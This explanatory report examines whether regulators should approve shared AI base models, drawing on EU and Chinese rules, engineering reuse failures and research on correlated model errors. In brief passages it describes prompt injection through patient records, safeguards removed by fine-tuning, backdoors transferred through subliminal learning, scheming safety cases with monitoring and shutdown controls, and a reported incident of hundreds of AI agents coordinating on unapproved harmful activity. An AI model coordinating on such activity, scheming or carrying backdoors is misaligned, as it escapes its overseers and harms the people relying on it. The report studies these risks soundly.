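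The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

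Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. Since a developer's updates count as the same model, a heavily retrained version of an older model could apparently also have until August 2027.

Official technical standards are further behind. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. It points providers to the code of practice instead. Providers can follow the code as a practical way to show compliance, but doing so does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

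If the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device, existing European law on medical devices already covers it, but the AI Act's additional requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products do not apply until 2 August 2028, more than a year and a half from now. Until then, most of the Act's scrutiny of the assistant will fall on the original model, even if the health firm has weakened that model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

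### Who should answer for modifications?

Williams and colleagues describe three options: duties on modifiers, duties on original developers, or only guidance and clearer liability law. The best choice depends largely on who controls the weights.

If the health firm fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service, the developer still holds the weights. It can inspect the training data, refuse dangerous requests, test the modified model and switch it off if something goes wrong. Under the European Commission's guidelines, control of the weights may help determine who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an online service. Duties on the original developer fit this case well. But Williams and colleagues warn that developers might respond by restricting modifications too heavily, which could hinder harmless products.

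Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer do most of this. Before release, it can filter the training data and test how easily others could make the model dangerous. It can publish a corrected version later, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have, and an order to withdraw the model wouldn't retrieve them either. If a published model can become dangerous after cheap fine-tuning, the authority has to either stop its release or accept that some people will modify it.

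For the riskiest modifications, Williams and colleagues suggest duties such as testing the changed model for new dangerous abilities and reporting risks and incidents. Modifiers may struggle to do this because they know too little about the original model. The EU's code of practice helps somewhat, because developers that sign it agree to send the necessary documentation to firms that build on their models, normally within 14 days of a request.

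Guidance and liability law would cost small firms the least, and would help most when the harm is visible and can be traced to a particular firm. A patient given the wrong dose could sue. It would be much harder to trace a cyberattack to whoever removed the safeguards from a published model, and that person might be unable to pay damages.

The table compares how the European and Chinese rules would probably treat different changes to an approved model in a service for the public.

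| Change | Training compute, compared with the original | Does the EU's compute test make the modifier a provider? | Likely procedure in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions and a safety filter | None | No | Registration |
| A tool that looks up patient records | None | No | Possibly registration; the local office decides |
| Fine-tuning on clinical conversations | Far below 1% | No | Full filing |
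| Reasoning training on the scale of R1 | About 5% | No | Full filing |
| Very large further training | More than one third | Yes | Full filing |

China's trigger applies to the health firm's harmless fine-tuning as well as to dangerous fine-tuning, while the European one applies to almost nobody. An approval scheme could instead require a firm to repeat a short set of safety tests after any change to the weights, with a full review only if the results changed markedly. Tests for refusals and for a few dangerous abilities would detect much of the accidental damage that O'Brien and colleagues describe. They would be less effective against a firm that wanted to hide its changes, and they would reduce the savings from sharing a base model.

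## Do approved components add up to a safe system?

The health firm can leave an approved base model's weights alone, add an approved filter, and still have a dangerous assistant. Suppose the records tool returns a patient's prescriptions exactly as the hospital stored them, but the hospital updates that database only once a week. The model correctly copies the listed dose, 10 mg, into its answer, and the filter passes the answer because 10 mg is an ordinary dose. But the patient's doctor halved the dose two days ago, so the patient takes twice the prescribed amount even though every component met its specification.

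### Reliable parts and safe systems

Engineers call a part reliable if it meets its specification, and an examiner can often check this by testing the part alone. Safety depends on how all the parts behave together, and on the people and procedures around them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies software accidents.

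Reliability does not guarantee safety. Dobbe points out that a very accurate facial recognition system can do more harm than an inaccurate one if its owner wants to persecute a minority. A system can also be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A hospital could likewise use an imperfect model fairly safely if a pharmacist checked every answer about doses.

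Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about misuse. A phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to open a malicious attachment, and the model that writes the message has no access to the attachment. A developer could reliably prevent such emails only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. They would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners. If they are right, certifying a base model could not guarantee that nobody will misuse it.

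They still see some use in examining models. They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse, and they accept that models should always refuse to produce some content, such as sexual images of children. They also recommend testing models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule is unhelpful.

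Some problems, such as a hidden backdoor, belong to the model itself. Everyone who builds on the weights gets the backdoor too, and an examiner who finds it can reject the model without knowing where it will be used. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen is similar, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. However, a model with neither problem can still be part of a dangerous product. A new tool can supply knowledge the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, answered well when a question came with the relevant passage. Examining a base model can therefore give an authority enough reason to reject it, but not enough to declare every product built on it safe.

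### How the car and aviation industries approve parts

Carmakers face the same problem when they buy software from suppliers who don't know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from a German electronics industry association, explains how this works. The supplier guesses what safety requirements a typical car would place on the part, develops the part to meet them, and records any conditions that the rest of the car must satisfy. These conditions are the part's *assumptions of use*. The supplier's safety argument then has the form

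assumptions of use hold → the part meets its assumed safety requirements

The supplier provides evidence that the part meets its assumed requirements if the other assumptions hold. The *integrator*, the company that puts the part into a product, must show that those assumptions hold in its own car and that the assumed requirements match the real ones. If they don't, the integrator has to add safety measures or find another part. The safety manual that comes with the part lists these conditions. In one such manual, the chip manufacturer Microchip tells integrators that they must fulfil all the listed assumptions.

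ZVEI's example of a steering lock shows why these conditions matter. The software should engage the lock only when the car is stationary, and it gets the car's speed from another computer. If that computer wrongly reports a speed of zero, the software could lock the steering on a motorway even if it is working correctly. The software must therefore check incoming speed data, and the rest of the car must supply a speed signal that meets the strictest safety level. Testing the lock software alone could not establish that the car supplies such a signal.

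The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) sets out a comparable procedure for American aviation, covering parts such as operating systems and software libraries. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the supplier states its assumptions about the aircraft system, the work left for the integrator, and whether its evidence satisfies the objective fully, partly or not at all. The integrator must confirm the assumptions and do the remaining work, which usually includes testing the part with the system's other software and hardware.

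The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a part only after approving a first product that contains it. A later integrator can reuse the part without another FAA review of the supplier's evidence, as long as the part is unchanged, the new use stays within the letter's limits and no new concerns arise. But the integrator still needs approval for its own system. Suppliers must also keep a list of everyone who uses the part and set up a way to share reports of faults.

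The FAA's scheme for reusable parts is more modest than an approved list that lets builders use a base model without reviewing it again. The FAA expects later uses to need less work, but it warns that a reusable part is unlikely to meet every objective by itself. The procedure is also optional, because the guidance describes only one of the acceptable ways to satisfy the FAA.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight because of software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to an assumption about how the rocket would fly.

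The rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4. Part of their software aligned the measuring equipment before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart a countdown after a late pause without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

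The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed within this range. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large to convert. This caused an error in the standby unit, which shut down as its specification required. The active unit ran the same software and shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned sharply, air pressure tore it apart, and its self-destruct system fired.

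The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them, leaving three unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They believed the three could not get too large, either because of physical limits or because the safety margin was wide. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had used flight-path data to check this. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit under those conditions.

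A full simulation of the flight could have revealed the fault, but in 1992 the project decided to simulate the two units instead of including the real ones, partly because they would already have passed their own tests. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

A safety manual could have stated the missing assumption in one line: "While alignment is running, the horizontal value stays between −32,768 and 32,767." An engineer could then have compared this with Ariane 5's planned flight path before launch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that suppliers of every mission-critical device should have to declare such limits, and recommended checking the assumptions in all flight software against those limits.

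Software reuse has contributed to other accidents besides Ariane 5. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes how NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after engineers adapted software from an earlier spacecraft. An equation in the old software included a conversion from imperial to metric units, but no comment mentioned it. When the engineers replaced the equation to suit a different thruster, they left out the conversion. Similarly, a software error that had been harmless in the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, contributed to patient deaths in the later Therac-25.

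Leveson and Weiss conclude that anyone reusing safety-critical software needs to know why its designers made their choices, what they assumed about its surroundings, and which hazards they considered. These cases show that a good record in one system is weak evidence about another when nobody has compared the two. They can't be used to estimate how often reuse goes wrong, because successful reuse rarely leads to an inquiry.

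### What the hospital's parts might assume

Suppose the health firm launches its assistant without the records tool, using an approved base model and an approved filter. A year later, it adds the tool so that patients can ask about their own prescriptions, but doesn't change the model or the filter. The table lists assumptions that the two certificates might contain.

| Part | Assumption of use | After the firm adds the records tool |
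|---|---|---|
| Base model | Input comes only from the firm's instructions and the patient's messages | Broken: it now includes doctors' notes and letters from outside the hospital |
| Base model | Input is no longer than 8,000 tokens, the most that examiners tested | Broken for patients with long records |
| Base model | Answers give general information, not advice about one person's treatment | Broken: patients ask about their own doses |
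| Base model | Output goes to a person and triggers no action in other software | Broken: the model now sends requests to the records system |
| Base model | Patients write in English | Still holds |
| Filter | All text from outside the firm passes through the filter before it reaches the model | Broken: records go straight to the model |
| Filter | The conversation alone shows whether an answer is dangerous | Broken: the danger may depend on the patient's record |
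| Filter | The firm uses the certified version and settings | Still holds |

The firm can fix some of these problems. It can shorten long records and send records through the filter. Filtering would help if someone had hidden an instruction to the model in a letter (known as prompt injection), though the filter's certificate might not cover that kind of text. If the tool can also change records, the firm could require a nurse to confirm each change.

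The filter's assumption about dangerous answers is harder to fix, because "Take 10 mg" looks the same whether it is right or wrong for a particular patient. The firm could also give the filter the patient's record, but the examiners never tested the filter on that task. The record also wouldn't help if it was out of date.

This can greatly change how much protection the filter provides. If the assistant has N conversations a year, a share p of them contain a dangerous answer, and the filter misses a share m of those answers, then the expected number that reach patients is

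N × p × m

With 20,000 conversations a year, one dangerous answer in every 1,000 and a filter that misses 5% of them, one dangerous answer a year would reach a patient. Suppose that, with the records tool, most dangerous answers are ordinary-looking doses given to the wrong person, and the filter misses 90% of all dangerous answers. Even if the assistant makes no more mistakes than before, 18 a year would reach patients. The 5% miss rate on the filter's certificate could still be correct for the standard test. These figures are illustrative. The firm would need to measure the miss rate, m, on the mistakes its own assistant makes.

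### Can anyone state the assumptions of a general-purpose model?

Some assumptions in the table are precise enough to check automatically, such as the length of the input or the version of the filter. Others are much vaguer than the limit on Ariane 5's alignment software. For example, an authority might want to call a model safe when its inputs resemble those in the examiners' tests, but there is no agreed way to measure that resemblance for ordinary language. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system can do, so evidence about one configuration may not apply to another.

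General-purpose models also come with many abilities that a particular product doesn't need. Reusable car software often has the same problem on a smaller scale, and according to ZVEI, ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions if the integrator can ensure they stay switched off. The health firm doesn't need its model to write computer code or discuss explosives. It can instruct the model not to and filter its output, but it can't reliably switch these abilities off. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler, specialised systems would often suit safety-critical work better. That may be good advice for calculating doses, but it would be hard to follow for an assistant that has to understand whatever a patient types.

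Researchers have started adapting *safety cases* to this problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they can include analyses of both whole systems and components. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes building safety cases from modules, each with its own guarantees and assumptions. In the hospital example, the filter's module might guarantee that certain requests never reach the model, and the model's module could then assume this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates that developers could combine into a full case.

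In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could use a real developer's safety argument as its component safety case. They imagined a company called RobotCorp that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write code for them. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm through *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. For the test, team members played RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks.

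RobotCorp could not rely on Google DeepMind's argument, which covered use inside Google and depended partly on Google's own oversight. A customer doesn't get that oversight when it buys the model. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, but RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and avoid injuries. Several objections to the original argument also remained unanswered, including that tools, memory and other added software might give the model a capacity for stealth that it lacked in testing. A similar doubt applies to the hospital's records tool.

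The team then narrowed the planned use to writing product code, and designed monitoring and emergency shutdown measures. It still lacked evidence that these would work, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to invest in better controls. Even the finished argument would have covered only three months, and a new model version would have needed fresh validation before adding code to the company's products.

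The exercise is weak evidence that the method works, because RobotCorp is fictional, the team was small, and one of its members had developed the method. It is better evidence that the safety case didn't transfer, because Google's oversight and the much higher damage threshold would be problems for almost any outside customer. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide component safety cases for their customers, and recommend that developers supply conditions of use like those in ISO 26262, descriptions of how the model can fail, and test results tied to a specific configuration.

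An authority could require this information before approving a base model. Until developers can describe safe conditions in general terms, the authority might have to approve specific configurations instead, such as a named model with a named filter and read-only access to one records system. Each new tool would then need its own tests, which would make the light check on each product more expensive and reduce the saving from a shared review.

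## What happens when many systems share the same flaw?

A flaw in an approved base model reaches every product built on it, whereas an out-of-date prescription database at one hospital endangers only that hospital's patients. Products that share a model may all fail on the same day or on the same question. This is the main argument against standardising on a few models. Its strength depends on how quickly harm grows as more systems fail at once, and on whether different models would fail together less often.

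### The cost of failing together

Suppose 100 hospitals each run an assistant, and each assistant has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. An average of one assistant fails per year, whether the causes are separate or shared. If the causes are independent, at least one assistant fails in 63% of years, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is below one in 10 million. If all the assistants depend on one model and fail only when it does, none fail in 99% of years and all 100 fail in the other 1%.

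A hundred failures at once may do far more damage than a hundred separate ones. When one assistant breaks, nurses can answer the questions and neighbouring hospitals can help. When they all break, nobody has staff to spare. A simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of the number of failures, so that two failures do four times as much harm as one. The expected harm is then

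independent failures: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 1² = 1.99

shared failures: 0.01 × 100² = 100

To break even, the shared model would have to be about 50 times less likely to fail, which means failing in one year out of 5,000 instead of one in 100.

The objection is much weaker if harm simply adds up, as it might when assistants give poor advice about mild rashes. Shared and separate models that are equally reliable then cause the same expected harm, so a shared model is better if it is even slightly more reliable. It might well be, because sharing makes deeper review practical. Fast repairs also weaken the objection. If harm also grows with the length of a failure, a shared fault that engineers fix in one day does about as much expected harm as separate faults that each last 50 days.

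The comparison so far also flatters the alternative, because different models are not independent. If the failures of any two assistants have a correlation of ρ, expected harm becomes

0.99 × (1 + 99ρ) + 1

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.26 between the errors of models from different families, using judgements read from the models' internal activity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, most from different companies.

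| Correlation between failures | Expected harm | How many times less likely to fail one shared model must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.26 | 27.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.39 | 40.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

A model could plausibly be three times more reliable than its rivals, but 50 times is hard to imagine. However, both correlations come from ordinary mistakes on test questions, and rare, serious failures could be either more correlated or less correlated than those.

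### When competitors use the same ranking

Firms that share a model can do worse even when the model works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate than the recruiters but identical for every customer. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the vendor's ranking can be accurate enough that both firms choose it, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own recruiters.

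A small example shows how this can happen. One of three applicants is good and the other two are equally poor. Each firm's recruiters rank the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 25% of the time. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, placing the good applicant first 56% of the time, second 24% of the time and last 20% of the time.

| Who uses the vendor | Chance that a firm using the vendor gets the good applicant | Chance that a firm using its own recruiters does | Chance that either firm does |
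|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| One firm | 45.0% | 38.8% | 83.8% |
| Both firms | 40.0% | – | 80.0% |

Each firm improves its own chances by switching to the vendor, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore switch, and both end up slightly worse off than before. If the vendor ranks the good applicant last, both firms miss that person, whereas two separate groups of recruiters would have two chances to notice them.

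This result depends on firms competing for something scarce, such as good employees or reliable borrowers. It doesn't apply to the hospital's assistant, because a correct answer in one hospital takes nothing away from another.

Even in hiring, the loss may be small. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe it as modest and limited to particular conditions. They add that one shared system could combine many separate judgements. In their simulations, such a combined ranking led to slightly better hires than separate rankings did, though they concede that building one might be too expensive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

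Using accurate models can matter more than using varied ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market using real résumés. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms hired the best people when each used one of the newest models, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

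Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. A system that always recommends whatever has worked best so far may never retry a good option that did badly at first by chance. Separate systems get different early results, so together they try more options. In simulations where users had to find the better of two options, users who all shared information got it wrong more often than users split into separate groups. This supports letting base models compete for a period before an authority settles on a standard.

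### Do the same people lose out everywhere?

An average error rate can hide a small group of people whom every system fails. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share that chance would predict. Suppose two lenders' systems each misjudge 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, both systems would misjudge the same 1%. If both actually misjudge the same 3%, the measure is 3% divided by 1%, or 3.

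The team trained models to predict outcomes such as loan decisions and employment, some on the same records and others on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so a regulator checking only accuracy would have missed the difference.

Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, systems built on CLIP, a shared image model, had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems from learning quirks of the photograph collection. For both images and text, training only a small final layer on top of the shared model produced systems with more failures in common than fine-tuning the whole model did.

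China's lighter procedure rewards firms for leaving a filed model's weights unchanged. This keeps the original review relevant but may also make products more likely to fail in the same ways, so an authority has to weigh one against the other. The evidence is too old, and the models studied too small, to show how much this would increase shared failures today.

Using different models only partly solves the problem. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable, but the models tended to reject the same applicants.

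Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs, so a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm determines the results. Their first point is a good answer for hiring but not for medical advice, because good advice for one patient doesn't leave less for others. If a shared model works poorly for patients who write in a certain dialect, those patients will get worse advice at every hospital that uses it, and nobody else will get better advice.

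### Different developers, similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Some agreement is natural, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

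Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike as developers improve their models.

In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An authority that approved both models to diversify would have gained almost nothing.

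Models' errors are also correlated on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

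Low correlation between pairs of models doesn't guarantee that one will work when the rest fail. Suppose three models each fail half of the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, just as independent models would. All three could still fail together a quarter of the time, or never.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model based on pairs of them predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few of those might have faulty answer keys, which would make every model look wrong. The result still suggests that checking approved models only in pairs can underestimate how often they all fail together.

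Similar output does not always mean similar reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which examined code from data science contests, found that AI coding assistants appear to make programmers' style more uniform while their approaches to a problem remain diverse. An authority would therefore learn more by comparing models' mistakes on the tasks it cares about than the style of their answers.

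### Traits that pass between models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they ask this "student" for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

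In the original experiments, the effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. Training on those numbers pushes the student's activity in the same direction. A different base model represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't have the same effect.

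This could matter a lot if an authority required everyone to use one base model. The health firm might buy artificial clinical conversations that another firm generated with its version of the approved model. If that version had a harmful trait, training on the conversations could pass it to the health firm's model, even if a careful reader found nothing wrong with them. A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors this way.

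It is unclear how often this would happen outside the laboratory. Many companies save money by training a small add-on to a model's weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they instead fine-tuned all the student's weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. In one case, a student chose wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% with no instructions, close to its original 9%.

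*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) challenges two of these limits. The researchers produced the effect while training all the weights, and between models that started from different weights and learned from different data. The effect was usually much weaker between different models. In their main experiments with number lists, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher liked the target animal more than any comparison student did. Among these, the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

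Tang and colleagues found that the advantage of different base models largely disappeared, with no consistent difference between related and unrelated models, when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which is another kind of distillation. Most of their detailed experiments tested preferences for animals in very small models, so they are weak evidence about dangerous traits in frontier systems. But they suggest that a record of a model's lineage should also name the models that produced its training data, because traits may pass through that data as well as through copied weights.

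### Would advanced systems all be safe or unsafe together?

In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AI system would probably determine whether later ones were *aligned*, meaning that they reliably pursued the aims their developers intended. Training such a system is expensive, so other organisations would tend to run copies of it, fine-tune it or reuse its training method. As a result, either most advanced systems would be aligned or most would be misaligned.

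If this is right, nobody could count on well-behaved systems to restrain badly behaved ones, and the first system would need exceptional care. A mandatory base model would make the outcome Hubinger describes more likely. It would also focus attention on one system before anyone else built on it, which is helpful if examiners can recognise misalignment but dangerous if they can't.

But a base model's good traits may be easier to lose than its flaws. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a few hundred training steps can remove safeguards. A hidden flaw could survive in many derived models because nobody knows to train it away, and backdoors are particularly hard to find. A misaligned base model could therefore affect most of the systems built on it, even though an aligned one wouldn't guarantee that they were all aligned.

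*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) mentions an incident that fits Hubinger's concern. In the 2026 Hugging Face hack, hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and refusals were rare. The incident shows that many agents can go wrong together, but it can't show whether a more varied group would have behaved better.

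### Cracked pipes in French reactors

France standardised its nuclear fleet, which made reactors cheaper to build and run but also led to a costly shared defect. In late 2021 the utility EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant during a scheduled inspection. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in a chemical environment that it would otherwise withstand. EDF shut down all four reactors of its newest operating design, then found the problem at Penly, a plant with an earlier design.

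In 2022 EDF inspected and repaired pipes across much of its fleet. At one point more than half of its 56 reactors were out of service, although some were down for ordinary maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. Nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over 40 years. Europe was already short of gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so replacement power was very expensive. In such conditions, harm grows faster than the number of failures.

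The fleet had more than one design, which limited the damage. The cracks mainly affected the 16 newest reactors, whose pipe layout put more stress on the welds. The 32 oldest reactors had a different layout and were little affected. If EDF had built all 56 to the newest design, the shortage could have been much worse.

Standardisation also made the problem easier to investigate. After the discovery at Civaux, EDF knew which other reactors had the same pipes and where to look for cracks. An operator with dozens of unrelated designs would have had fewer reactors at risk from this layout, but learned less from each inspection. The repairs still took months, because workers had to cut out and replace sections of pipe at each plant.

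### The Airbus recall

Airbus corrected a shared fault much faster. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. At least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family then in service. The European Union's aviation regulator made the work compulsory the same day. Engineers could fix most of the aircraft within a few hours by reinstalling the previous software version, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

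The fault had spread around the world because the aircraft shared a design and a software update. But airlines had records of which computer and software each aircraft carried, regulators could ground unrepaired aircraft, and an older version with a good safety record was available. An authority overseeing a shared AI model would need equivalents of all three. It could require providers to keep an earlier approved version available and builders to report which version they run, but it still couldn't recall published weights.

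The comparison with aircraft also somewhat understates the risk of a shared flaw in AI. Thousands of aircraft flew with the faulty software for almost a month between the JetBlue flight and the recall. That was tolerable largely because the radiation rarely caused trouble and affected one aircraft at a time. Someone who discovers how to bypass a shared model's safeguards can, within hours, try the same method on every product that uses the model.

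### How much independence several approved models would buy

An authority could reduce the risk by approving several models and encouraging builders to spread themselves among them. Suppose the 100 hospitals divide evenly among k models, each with a 1% chance of failing and with a correlation of ρ between any two. The number of independent models that would give the same protection is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

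and the expected harm is 99/n + 1.

Kohli used the same formula for n to study panels of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

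| Approved models | Equivalent independent models if ρ is 0.39 | Expected harm if ρ is 0.39 | Expected harm if the models are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 69.8 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 51.7 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 45.6 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 42.6 | 6.0 |

At the correlation Kohli measured, approving five models instead of one would roughly halve the expected harm. Approving another fifteen would reduce the remaining harm by less than a fifth, and each would need its own full review. However many models were approved, they would reduce expected harm no more than about 2.6 independent models would.

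Choosing models that differ more would help, but perhaps not much. Tieman and Markou looked for differences in how models construct their answers by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority voting than comparable groups. Kim and colleagues suggest tracking correlated errors with data that leaderboards already collect. An authority could run the same check with little effort before approving another model, and it would easily have flagged the Google and Writer pair.

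Similar limits apply when one model checks another, as the safety filter does in the hospital's assistant. Gorbett and colleagues show that if two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the assistant's model accepts 10% of false claims about medicines and the filter accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, 2.9% would get past both. Switching to a filter from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would lower this to 2.2%. A filter from the same family with half the error rate would lower it to 1.9%.

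In the team's tests, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements. With another method, it slightly increased that share. A hospital should therefore not choose a less accurate filter just because another company made it.

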